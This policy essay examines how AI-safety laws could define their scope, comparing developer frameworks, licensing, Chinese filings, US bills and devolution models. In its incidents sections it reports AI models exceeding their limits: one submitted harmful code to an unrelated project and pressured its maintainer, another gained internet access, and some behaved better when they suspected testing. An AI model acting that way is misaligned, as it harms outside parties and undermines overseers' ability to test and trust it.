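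In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but still says that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That leaves both the test for stopping and the decision to stop with Anthropic.

### Knowledge and speed

The best argument for letting developers write the lists is that they know more than legislators. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the performance of unreleased models, the company's use of computing power and the daily work of its staff. A legislative committee could hardly have drafted that threshold in 2025, and California's lawmakers did not attempt to. If the law had limited the frameworks to the state's three kinds of disaster, the public might have learned much less about the acceleration.

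Developers can also change their lists quickly. Anthropic's policy page lists four further versions between the February rewrite and 8 July 2026, whereas changing one entry in the Scottish list for the assisted dying bill took about 17 months. In the cost model above, this speed could make *T*, the time a harmful activity continues before someone amends the list, very short, but only if the developer wants to add the entry. The same procedure also lets the developer remove an entry just as fast.

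Developers sometimes do real work to meet goals they write for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company finished in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

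### Interest and enforcement

A developer has the strongest reason to leave a danger off its list when its business depends on the dangerous activity, as it may with automated research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic's investors are paying for an activity that its safety policy lists as a danger. To its credit, the company did list the danger and say that the threshold had been met, but it attached no consequence that would noticeably slow the work.

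Enforcement is weak even where a promise is legally binding. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act's whistleblower protections help, but an employee can more easily report a broken promise than one the developer never made. The penalties are also small relative to the companies' size. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.001 per cent of Anthropic's cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion.

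Outside reviewers have also depended on the developer's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR was in a stronger position for the November study because it could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected its findings.

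The argument from knowledge supports requiring developers to search for dangers and report them. It gives much less support to letting them decide alone how to respond, since that decision depends on how much risk other people should bear. Amodei seems to accept some of this. In his November essay, he calls for laws on risk assessment, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and for speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors without people. Some bills before Congress would go further and require approval for certain models.

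### What the outside auditors would check

Six companies promised more outside scrutiny when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the commitments as voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

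The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By the same date, each company must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

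On these terms, the auditors would most likely check whether a company's safety controls exist, work as described and meet its internal standards. That would be useful, since an auditor with good access might have caught the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report, or told the public that "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97. But the deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which are themselves internal. An auditor who tests controls against a company's own standards can find one that fails, but may have no control to test for a danger the company left off its list.

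## Could a developer be limited to what has been approved?

A permission list would stop a company from acting until somebody outside it agreed, whereas an auditor can check only the controls the company has. China has required this kind of approval for public chatbots since 2023. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it for the most advanced models in the United States. Any such law must first specify which of the developer's acts need approval.

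### Which acts could need approval?

A regulator could not sensibly approve a general-purpose model one use at a time, because different uses draw on the same abilities. A company may ask a model to find a flaw in its software so it can fix it, and a criminal may look for the same flaw to break in. A list that permitted "finding software flaws" would allow both, while leaving it out would take away a use that programmers rely on. Customers choose the uses, so the developer would have to check every request against the list, and in practice it would give that job to another model.

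The developer chooses whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff use it and whether to release it. These decisions are few enough for a regulator to examine one by one.

| Act that needs approval | What the regulator can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The plan, the computing power and the security around it | Abilities that nobody can measure until the model exists |
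| Internal use | The trained model and the access staff will give it | Accidents during training and early testing |
| Release | The finished product and its safeguards | Whatever the developer did with the model beforehand |

A regulator has the most evidence at release, but by then the developer may have used the model for months. Approval before training could prevent more, but the regulator would have to decide based on the project's size and the results of smaller models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would intervene this early. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

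The law also has to define when an approved model becomes a new one. Developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools. A model approved as a chatbot could do much more damage if it controlled a company's computers, even with the same parameters. If only new training needed approval, a developer could add the most dangerous features afterwards, but requiring approval for every change would leave the regulator with a queue of trivial applications.

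### China's filing system

China ties approval to public release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works like a licence, because companies wait for the authorities to accept it before they launch. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops the technology or uses it internally without offering it to the public in China.

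The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Once a model has been examined and filed, products built on it go through a lighter registration with local offices instead of repeating the full process, and 105 did so in 2024.

The first services, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect. Later applicants seem to have waited longer. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's first application had failed for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. The regulator's totals don't show how many companies failed or gave up, so they can't show how many harmless services the system kept off the market.

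The assessment itself relies on a list of 31 risks, which China's cybersecurity standards committee set out in a technical document in February 2024. Most concern content, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The applicant needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

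The Chinese system shows that a regulator can approve large numbers of models at release. It is much weaker evidence that approval would stop a catastrophe, because a model could pass a test of its political answers and still be dangerous in some way the test does not cover. A permission list stops an unapproved model by default, but it protects against unforeseen dangers only if the reviewers can look beyond their checklist.

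### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, of the three, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
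|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Before internal use | No approval that its release rule would require | Government evaluators test the model | No approval |
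| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company | Independent organisations |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised version of a bill introduced in July |

Schiff had argued for legislation in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and he favoured independent monitors inside AI companies. His office's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the Act as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous development. Hashim and colleagues say that the Act's approval rule would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice began more loosely in June, when President Trump signed an order for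 voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as ArcaMax reported.

The SAFE AI Act covers more of what a developer does. Its evaluators would test a model before internal deployment as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require a company to maintain a set level of human oversight, or to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

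Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased unless officials approve it, whereas under the SAFE AI Act, a model that meets the standards could presumably go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary blocked it. The SAFE AI Act is therefore not a pure permission list, although it reaches further into the company. Its sponsors also want states to be able to set stricter rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

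The FRONTIER Act leaves unlisted matters mostly to the developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart". Anyone who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.

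The July version also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, violating such an order could lead to a fine of up to $10 million and criminal charges. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk using California's two figures, for casualties and for property damage. Its definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so the danger need not come from a release. But the harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind.

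The first draft of Trahan's bill, in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and the July version would have overridden them in three narrower areas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were still pairing a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws in September. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service.

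LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties for the July version. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. Only the SAFE AI Act now has a Republican backer, Maloy. No bill had become law by early December, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

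### A power to block, with its own list

Even a bill that lets the government block a model can leave the developer to decide how to handle dangers the bill doesn't list. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's two figures. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. If officials had found a fourth kind of danger, they would have had to ask Congress to add it.

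Anthropic's spokesperson called these "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June. Critics thought the policies would make matters worse. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. Four days after the draft appeared, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise it.

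A narrow emergency power can still be useful, since companies know exactly when the government may intervene. But a power limited to "imminent" disasters on a closed list is difficult to use, because officials would have to show that a listed kind of disaster was close, using evidence that the developer mostly holds.

### Two incidents outside any release decision

Approval at release would not have prevented two of the year's more worrying incidents. The first happened in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted harmful code to a real software project that had no part in the test, and pressured the project's maintainer. The Institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*,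 says that no harm resulted.

Anthropic had announced the model in June, so no release decision was pending. A public body was testing what the model could do, and a licensing authority would get its evidence the same way. Requiring approval would probably lead to more such tests, often on models with fewer safeguards than the public version. The law would need rules for the tests, such as who may connect a model to the internet and who watches it.

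The second incident involved a model still in research. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

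The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not have covered this model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer, but testing before internal deployment might have come too late if a model in training did not count as deployed. The power to demand human oversight during development fits the problem better. An emergency order could in principle have stopped the work, but officials would first have had to learn of the problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have required an imminent catastrophic risk, and limited internet access probably would not have qualified.

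Jacobs cited incidents like these as a reason for her bill, saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She is right that they call for controls before release, but approval at release is still useful because a released model reaches far more people and may be impossible to recall.

OpenAI's new procedure is a permission list by act, and the company gives the approvals. A law could use the same stages and give some decisions to a regulator. That would be easier than inventing stages that fit no company's work, although developers and officials could still disagree about when research ends and internal use begins.

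### Who should have to prove that a model is safe?

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act argue mainly that developers should bear the burden of proof. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. Jacobs objected that companies now write their own rules, and said that safety should not depend on a company's promise. Their argument matters most when the evidence is unclear, because an inconclusive test lets a release go ahead if the government must prove danger but holds it back if the developer must prove safety.

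Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because the developer has the model, the test records and the staff who built the model. A permission list also gives the developer a reason to produce evidence, since it cannot proceed without any, although it may still choose the evidence that suits it. The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case, because approval ends a mistaken delay but there may be no way to undo the harm from a mistaken release.

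In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later, the Washington Post reported, he told another hearing that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology.

The strength of the objection about foreign rivals depends on which act needs approval. China already requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to its public, so American companies would not be the only ones that need approval for release. But the Chinese Measures don't require approval for training or internal use, though they do set standards for training data. An American regulator could require foreign companies to get approval before selling in the United States, but it could not easily stop them from training models at home. The objection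 is therefore strongest against requiring approval for training or internal use, the kind of approval that would have done most about OpenAI's incident.

Delay does harm even without rivals, and in the cost model above, the harm from a slow enough review outweighed the benefit of a permission list. Congress could set a deadline, but it would have to decide what happens when the deadline passes. If the AI model then counted as approved, a slow regulator would hand the decision back to the developer. If it didn't, officials would lose little by being late. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. The emergency power would apply almost at once.

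### Weak tests and strong incumbents

OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework relied on outside audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the most important requirements depended on methods "that do not yet exist". An approval system would depend on those methods even more, because the regulator would have to turn the results into a yes or no.

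The Institute that ran the UK test repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. A regulator that saw only the lower attack rate could approve a model for the wrong reason.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a developer should not release what nobody can test. That is reasonable when there is serious evidence of a particular danger, but no test can rule out every danger, and a regulator that demanded complete proof of safety would approve nothing. The regulator therefore needs a standard of evidence short of certainty, and any such standard protects less when the tests are weak.

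Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, said in a statement on Capitol Releases supporting the July version of the FRONTIER Act that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This is a good argument against putting detailed tests in a statute, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should need approval. The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, and they could update their tests without a new law while the developer still had to wait for a decision.

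Verifiers that compete for developers' business may go easy on them. Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still hope to be hired again, and a developer could choose the one least likely to cause trouble. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not have that incentive, but they may come to see the work as the developer does if they spend years in its offices or hope for a job there. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI developers have the money and expertise to try this.

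Licensing could also protect companies that already have licences. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that restricting who may build and use powerful models would concentrate power in a few hands. Lawmakers have tried to limit this by exempting smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said in the statement on Capitol Releases that it covered "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not startups.

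A high threshold protects most small firms, including those that only build products on somebody else's model. It does less for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because that company would need approval just as it became a serious competitor and would have less money to spend on evidence. Howard's concern also applies to the models that licensed companies keep for themselves. If the law required approval only for release, a large developer could use a model for its own research while waiting for permission to sell it, and a rival without such a model would not have that advantage.

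## How can a scope rule be drafted to deal with matters nobody foresaw?

A drafter can decide in advance who will deal with an unforeseen activity, how soon and on what information. One way is to word the entries in a list so that they can cover new cases. Another is to write a procedure that gives officials time to examine a new activity before it causes harm. Devolution statutes contain examples of both, and all of them have drawbacks.

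### Choosing the words

Short, broad entries in a reserved list last longest, as "product safety and liability" has in Scotland, but courts have to decide their limits. A precise entry is easier to obey and enforce, but technology can change enough within months that the entry no longer covers it.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that more training meant more ability. That same month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill at mathematics and programming to spending longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at both but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. According to Caputo (2025), the threshold had seemed sensible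 because, while companies improved their models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training, regulators could track computing resources and roughly predict what the next model would do.

A threshold also raises questions about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about the computation that produces artificial training data, about failed runs that a developer restarts, and about models that keep learning after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold discovering a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a successor below the threshold. The drafter would have to say whether the law covers the successor.

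*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defends training computation as a measure that is easy to define and verify, and points out that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. This defence was stronger when about 99 per cent of a model's training computation went into the first stage.

A head can also define its subject by referring to another document, either as it stood on a fixed date, like Scotland's heads on named Acts, or as later amended. Including later amendments avoids gaps like the one for new health professions, but it lets whoever writes the document change the head's scope. If a head referred to an industry standard "as amended", the standards committee could change its scope, just as California lets developers rewrite the frameworks they must follow.

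A clause that extends a list to similar matters, like Australia's "other like services", covers inventions that nobody has named. Australian judges disagreed about what a new service had to resemble, so a drafter should state which features count. An AI law could cover a listed activity and "any other activity that gives a model comparable access or independence". Developers would then know that a product's purpose and training don't count in the comparison.

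American drafters can rely less on such clauses. Federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect Congress to authorize an agency clearly before it decides a question of major importance. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats both developments as relevant to writing a definition. An agency that used the word "comparable" to regulate something economically important could easily lose in court.

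### Northern Ireland's middle category

The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* has two lists of matters that belong to Westminster. The Northern Ireland Assembly may legislate on "excepted" matters, which include defence, the currency and nuclear energy, only through provisions that are ancillary to something else. It may legislate on "reserved" matters if the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a UK minister, consents. The Assembly gives firearms, broadcasting, intellectual property and consumer safety as examples of reserved matters. Anything on neither list is "transferred", and the Assembly controls it.

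"Reserved" is therefore a weaker restriction in Northern Ireland than in Scotland. The Northern Ireland Assembly could ask for consent to a single bill on the safety of AI products for consumers, whereas the Scottish Parliament would need a change to its list of reserved matters.

The Assembly's Presiding Officer checks each bill when a member introduces it and again before the final vote, by which time amendments may have changed it. If the bill deals with a reserved matter, the Presiding Officer normally has to refer it to the Secretary of State. The Assembly cannot continue until the Secretary of State consents or replies that the bill does not deal with a reserved matter. The Presiding Officer does not have to refer a bill that deals with a reserved matter only in a way ancillary to transferred ones, though the Secretary of State can still refuse such a bill at the end.

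A bill with consent normally goes before the UK Parliament for 20 sitting days. If at least 20 members of either House sign a motion against it, the bill waits until the House rejects the motion or its supporters withdraw it. Otherwise the bill goes forward without a vote. In an urgent case the Secretary of State can let the bill become law first and give Parliament its 20 days afterwards. If either House then votes against the new Act, the government can repeal it by order.

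The Secretary of State can also decline to submit a bill for royal assent, the last step before it becomes law, if he considers it incompatible with national security, public safety or public order. He can do this even if the bill's subject is on neither list.

An order can move a matter between the reserved and transferred categories. The Assembly must first vote for the change with support from both nationalists and unionists, and both Houses of Parliament must then approve the order. Policing and justice became transferred matters in 2010, after an agreement at Hillsborough, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The Power to Make Laws*. An order cannot change excepted matters, so changing those takes a new Act.

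The consent procedure has rarely been used heavily. The Cabinet Office's *Devolution and You*, a guide from about 2017, says that the Assembly had not legislated on reserved matters "to any significant degree". The Assembly has also spent several years suspended or without ministers. A frontier developer would probably need consent far more often, so the Northern Irish record cannot show whether a regulator would keep up with the requests.

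### Consent for a developer

A law on AI could copy the three categories. It could forbid a few acts outright, such as releasing a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It could require consent for others, such as connecting an untested model to the internet or letting a model run experiments without a person approving each one. The developer would decide everything else.

The main benefit of requiring consent for a listed activity, rather than banning it, is that a mistake in the list does less harm. A ban on something harmless lasts until the legislature amends the law, whereas a regulator that can give consent can allow each harmless case as it comes up. A drafter who is unsure about an activity can therefore list it with less risk of blocking useful work for years.

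The double check would also suit AI. A regulator could consent to a training run on the basis of the developer's plans, then check again before staff start using the finished model, which may have abilities the plans did not cover. An exception for ancillary matters would spare the developer from applying for consent whenever an engineer tested a small change.

A consent rule works only if somebody notices that an act needs consent. In the Northern Ireland Assembly this is the Presiding Officer, who loses nothing when a bill is delayed. A developer's compliance officer works for the company that wants to go ahead, so the law would need inspections, protection for whistleblowers, or penalties large enough to deter violations. An AI law also should not copy the Assembly's vote on moving matters between categories, because an equivalent vote by companies would give them a veto over new restrictions.

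The regulator also needs a deadline for responding. The Wales Governance Centre and the Constitution Unit suggested two options for the functions of UK ministers in Wales. Consent could be presumed unless the UK government refused within a set time, or the law could list the functions that needed express consent. A law on AI could combine the two. Consent to most acts would be automatic after, say, 30 days unless the regulator refused, but the developer would have to wait for an answer about any act that could cause an irreversible loss. This would limit the damage from a slow regulator without allowing the most dangerous acts to go ahead just because it had not replied.

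### Amending quickly and stopping temporarily

A consent list still lets the developer decide on unlisted acts, so the law also needs a quick way to add to the list. Under the EU's method for high-risk uses, an addition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. This is faster than Scotland's three votes because the legislature doesn't have to act for a change to pass. However, a restriction may take effect with little debate, and an agency that proposes the entries may enlarge its own powers.

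A temporary stop, like the one-year bans that British ministers could place on new drugs, is faster still. The Secretary of State's refusal on grounds of public safety is similar but has no expiry date.

Without stated criteria, such a power can become arbitrary. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* complains that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer cannot prepare to meet criteria it has not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. A statute can reduce the problem by listing the grounds for stopping a model, requiring written reasons and setting an expiry date for each order. But grounds as narrow as those in Anthropic's draft bill would not cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

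### What should the heads name?

A head can name a use, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. It can also name a capability, such as being able to help design a weapon, or an outcome, such as a death. The choice affects when a regulator can enforce the rule. It can test for a capability before release, but can act on a forbidden use or outcome only after somebody has misused the model or suffered harm.

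Legislatures mostly define the scope of AI rules by naming uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters, including the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statutes, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills for rules on general-purpose AI. They worked from the original texts, with AI help for much of the extraction, and submitted their results for each jurisdiction to an outside expert. When a complete search found no rule on a topic, they recorded the absence as a finding. They left out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish the rules.

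They found 127 prohibitions, and sorted them by target:

| Target | Prohibitions |
|---|---|
| A use | 90 |
| A capability | 24 |
| An outcome | 13 |

Prohibitions on conduct were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on capability. About half of the conduct prohibitions were legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions came from the United Arab Emirates. No prohibition set a capability threshold at which it took effect.

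Most of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. Fifty-six per cent gave no method for detecting a breach. Among those that did, the monitor was usually the regulated company or agency itself, and only 14 per cent named somebody independent. Absolute bans were less likely than conditional ones to include a method of detection, and 27 of the 39 had none.

These figures give every provision equal weight, so a sentence in an ethics charter counts as much as a section of a criminal statute. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan wrote more than half of the prohibitions on use. The study also excludes the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. It is good evidence of what legislators find easy to write, but weaker evidence of how many AI activities the law restrains.

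Legislators may find capabilities hard to describe. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control over a model, no two of which share a threshold. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, while New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice directs developers not to proceed in some circumstances.

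If capability heads limit a law to models with a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for that ability, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue. A duty to test would reduce this incentive, but developers could still choose easy tests.

For a frontier developer, the most useful heads may therefore name the company's own acts: training a model, giving it access to a network, letting it work without supervision, or releasing it. These acts leave records that a regulator can check before anyone outside the company is harmed. Capability tests could then determine which conditions apply to each act, but not whether the law applies.

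### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the law's coverage depend on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer would have duties for all its risky activities, whichever model they involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to particular duties, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

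Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. It makes sense to approve each medicine because what its maker does after it leaves the factory does not usually make it more dangerous. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own procedures, so American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions.

A rule based on examining models one at a time could miss dangers that do not belong to any one model. A spy might steal a method for training models, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A developer might own one model that can plan and act by itself but lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together.

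Company-level rules also avoid the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found. It would also report any major decision between those dates that was likely to substantially increase its models' abilities or the risk of severe harm. Whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a product would make no legal difference.

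One objection is that a company could split itself into several smaller ones, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. Their reply seems right for subsidiaries, but less so for an independent partner that does part of the research.

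They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a cheap model could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for companies with billion-dollar budgets would not be enough. They say they have no "very good answer" for the risks outside their proposal, and recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

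Automated research could eventually weaken the spending test too, if AI finds ways to train capable models with less computation and therefore less money. Spending would probably remain a useful test for longer than computation, because the leading companies tend to spend whatever they can raise, but the legislature would still have to review the spending threshold.

Company-level regulation could also come from the industry. A 2026 article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, an idea then under consideration inside the US executive branch. Its rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could extend its rules to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that it would regulate too much, but the article argues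 that carefully designed governance can guard against both.

### One case under three clauses

Suppose a company has trained a model that it does not plan to release. It wants the model to propose experiments on training methods, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, while researchers look over a sample of the results. The company will use the best methods to build its next model.

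Parts of this already happen. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, for generating data, and for multi-step tasks that a model carries out itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report does not say that Model 2 ran research without supervision.

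In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A law that applied only to release would not cover models kept for internal use.

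The following clauses, written for this example, treat the case differently. A prohibition list might read:

> A frontier developer must not release a model that gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or use a model to attack a computer system without the owner's permission.

A permission list might read:

> A frontier developer must not train, use or release a frontier model except for a purpose, and within limits, that the regulator has approved in writing.

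A prohibition list with notice and a temporary stop might read:

> (1) A frontier developer must not do anything listed in the Schedule.
>
> (2) It must notify the regulator at least 30 days before giving a model work, access or independence that could substantially increase the risk of serious harm or the speed of its AI research.
>
> (3) The regulator may at any time suspend an activity that requires notice, for up to six months, if it reasonably suspects a risk of serious harm. It must give reasons, and may renew the suspension once.
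>
> (4) Companies under common control count as one developer.

| | Prohibition list | Permission list | Notice and temporary stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the research | The developer | The regulator | The developer, unless the regulator orders a stop |
| When | Whenever the developer likes | Before the work starts | During the 30 days, or at any later time |
| On what information | The developer's own tests, which it need not share | The application, and anything else the regulator demands before approving | The notice at first, and later evidence from the work itself |

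The company doesn't need to evade the prohibition list, because neither entry mentions research. If a legislature added an entry against using a model for AI research "without human review", the company could have an employee approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them, or describe the work as software testing. Like the chemists who altered listed drugs, it would change what the entry described and still get the same effect.

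Under the permission list, the work is unlawful until the regulator approves it, so the company's best chance is that a broadly worded approval already covers it. Experiments on training code might count as "software development", just as farm wages counted as agriculture in Wales. The regulator can make this harder by approving particular permissions, such as which computers the model may use and which actions need a person's agreement.

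An honest application could also mislead the regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had revealed kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the model's persistence let it work for long periods but also gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want. A regulator relying on the original tests might well have approved the same use. The permission clause above would therefore need to let the regulator withdraw an approval, just as the notice clause already lets it suspend work at any time.

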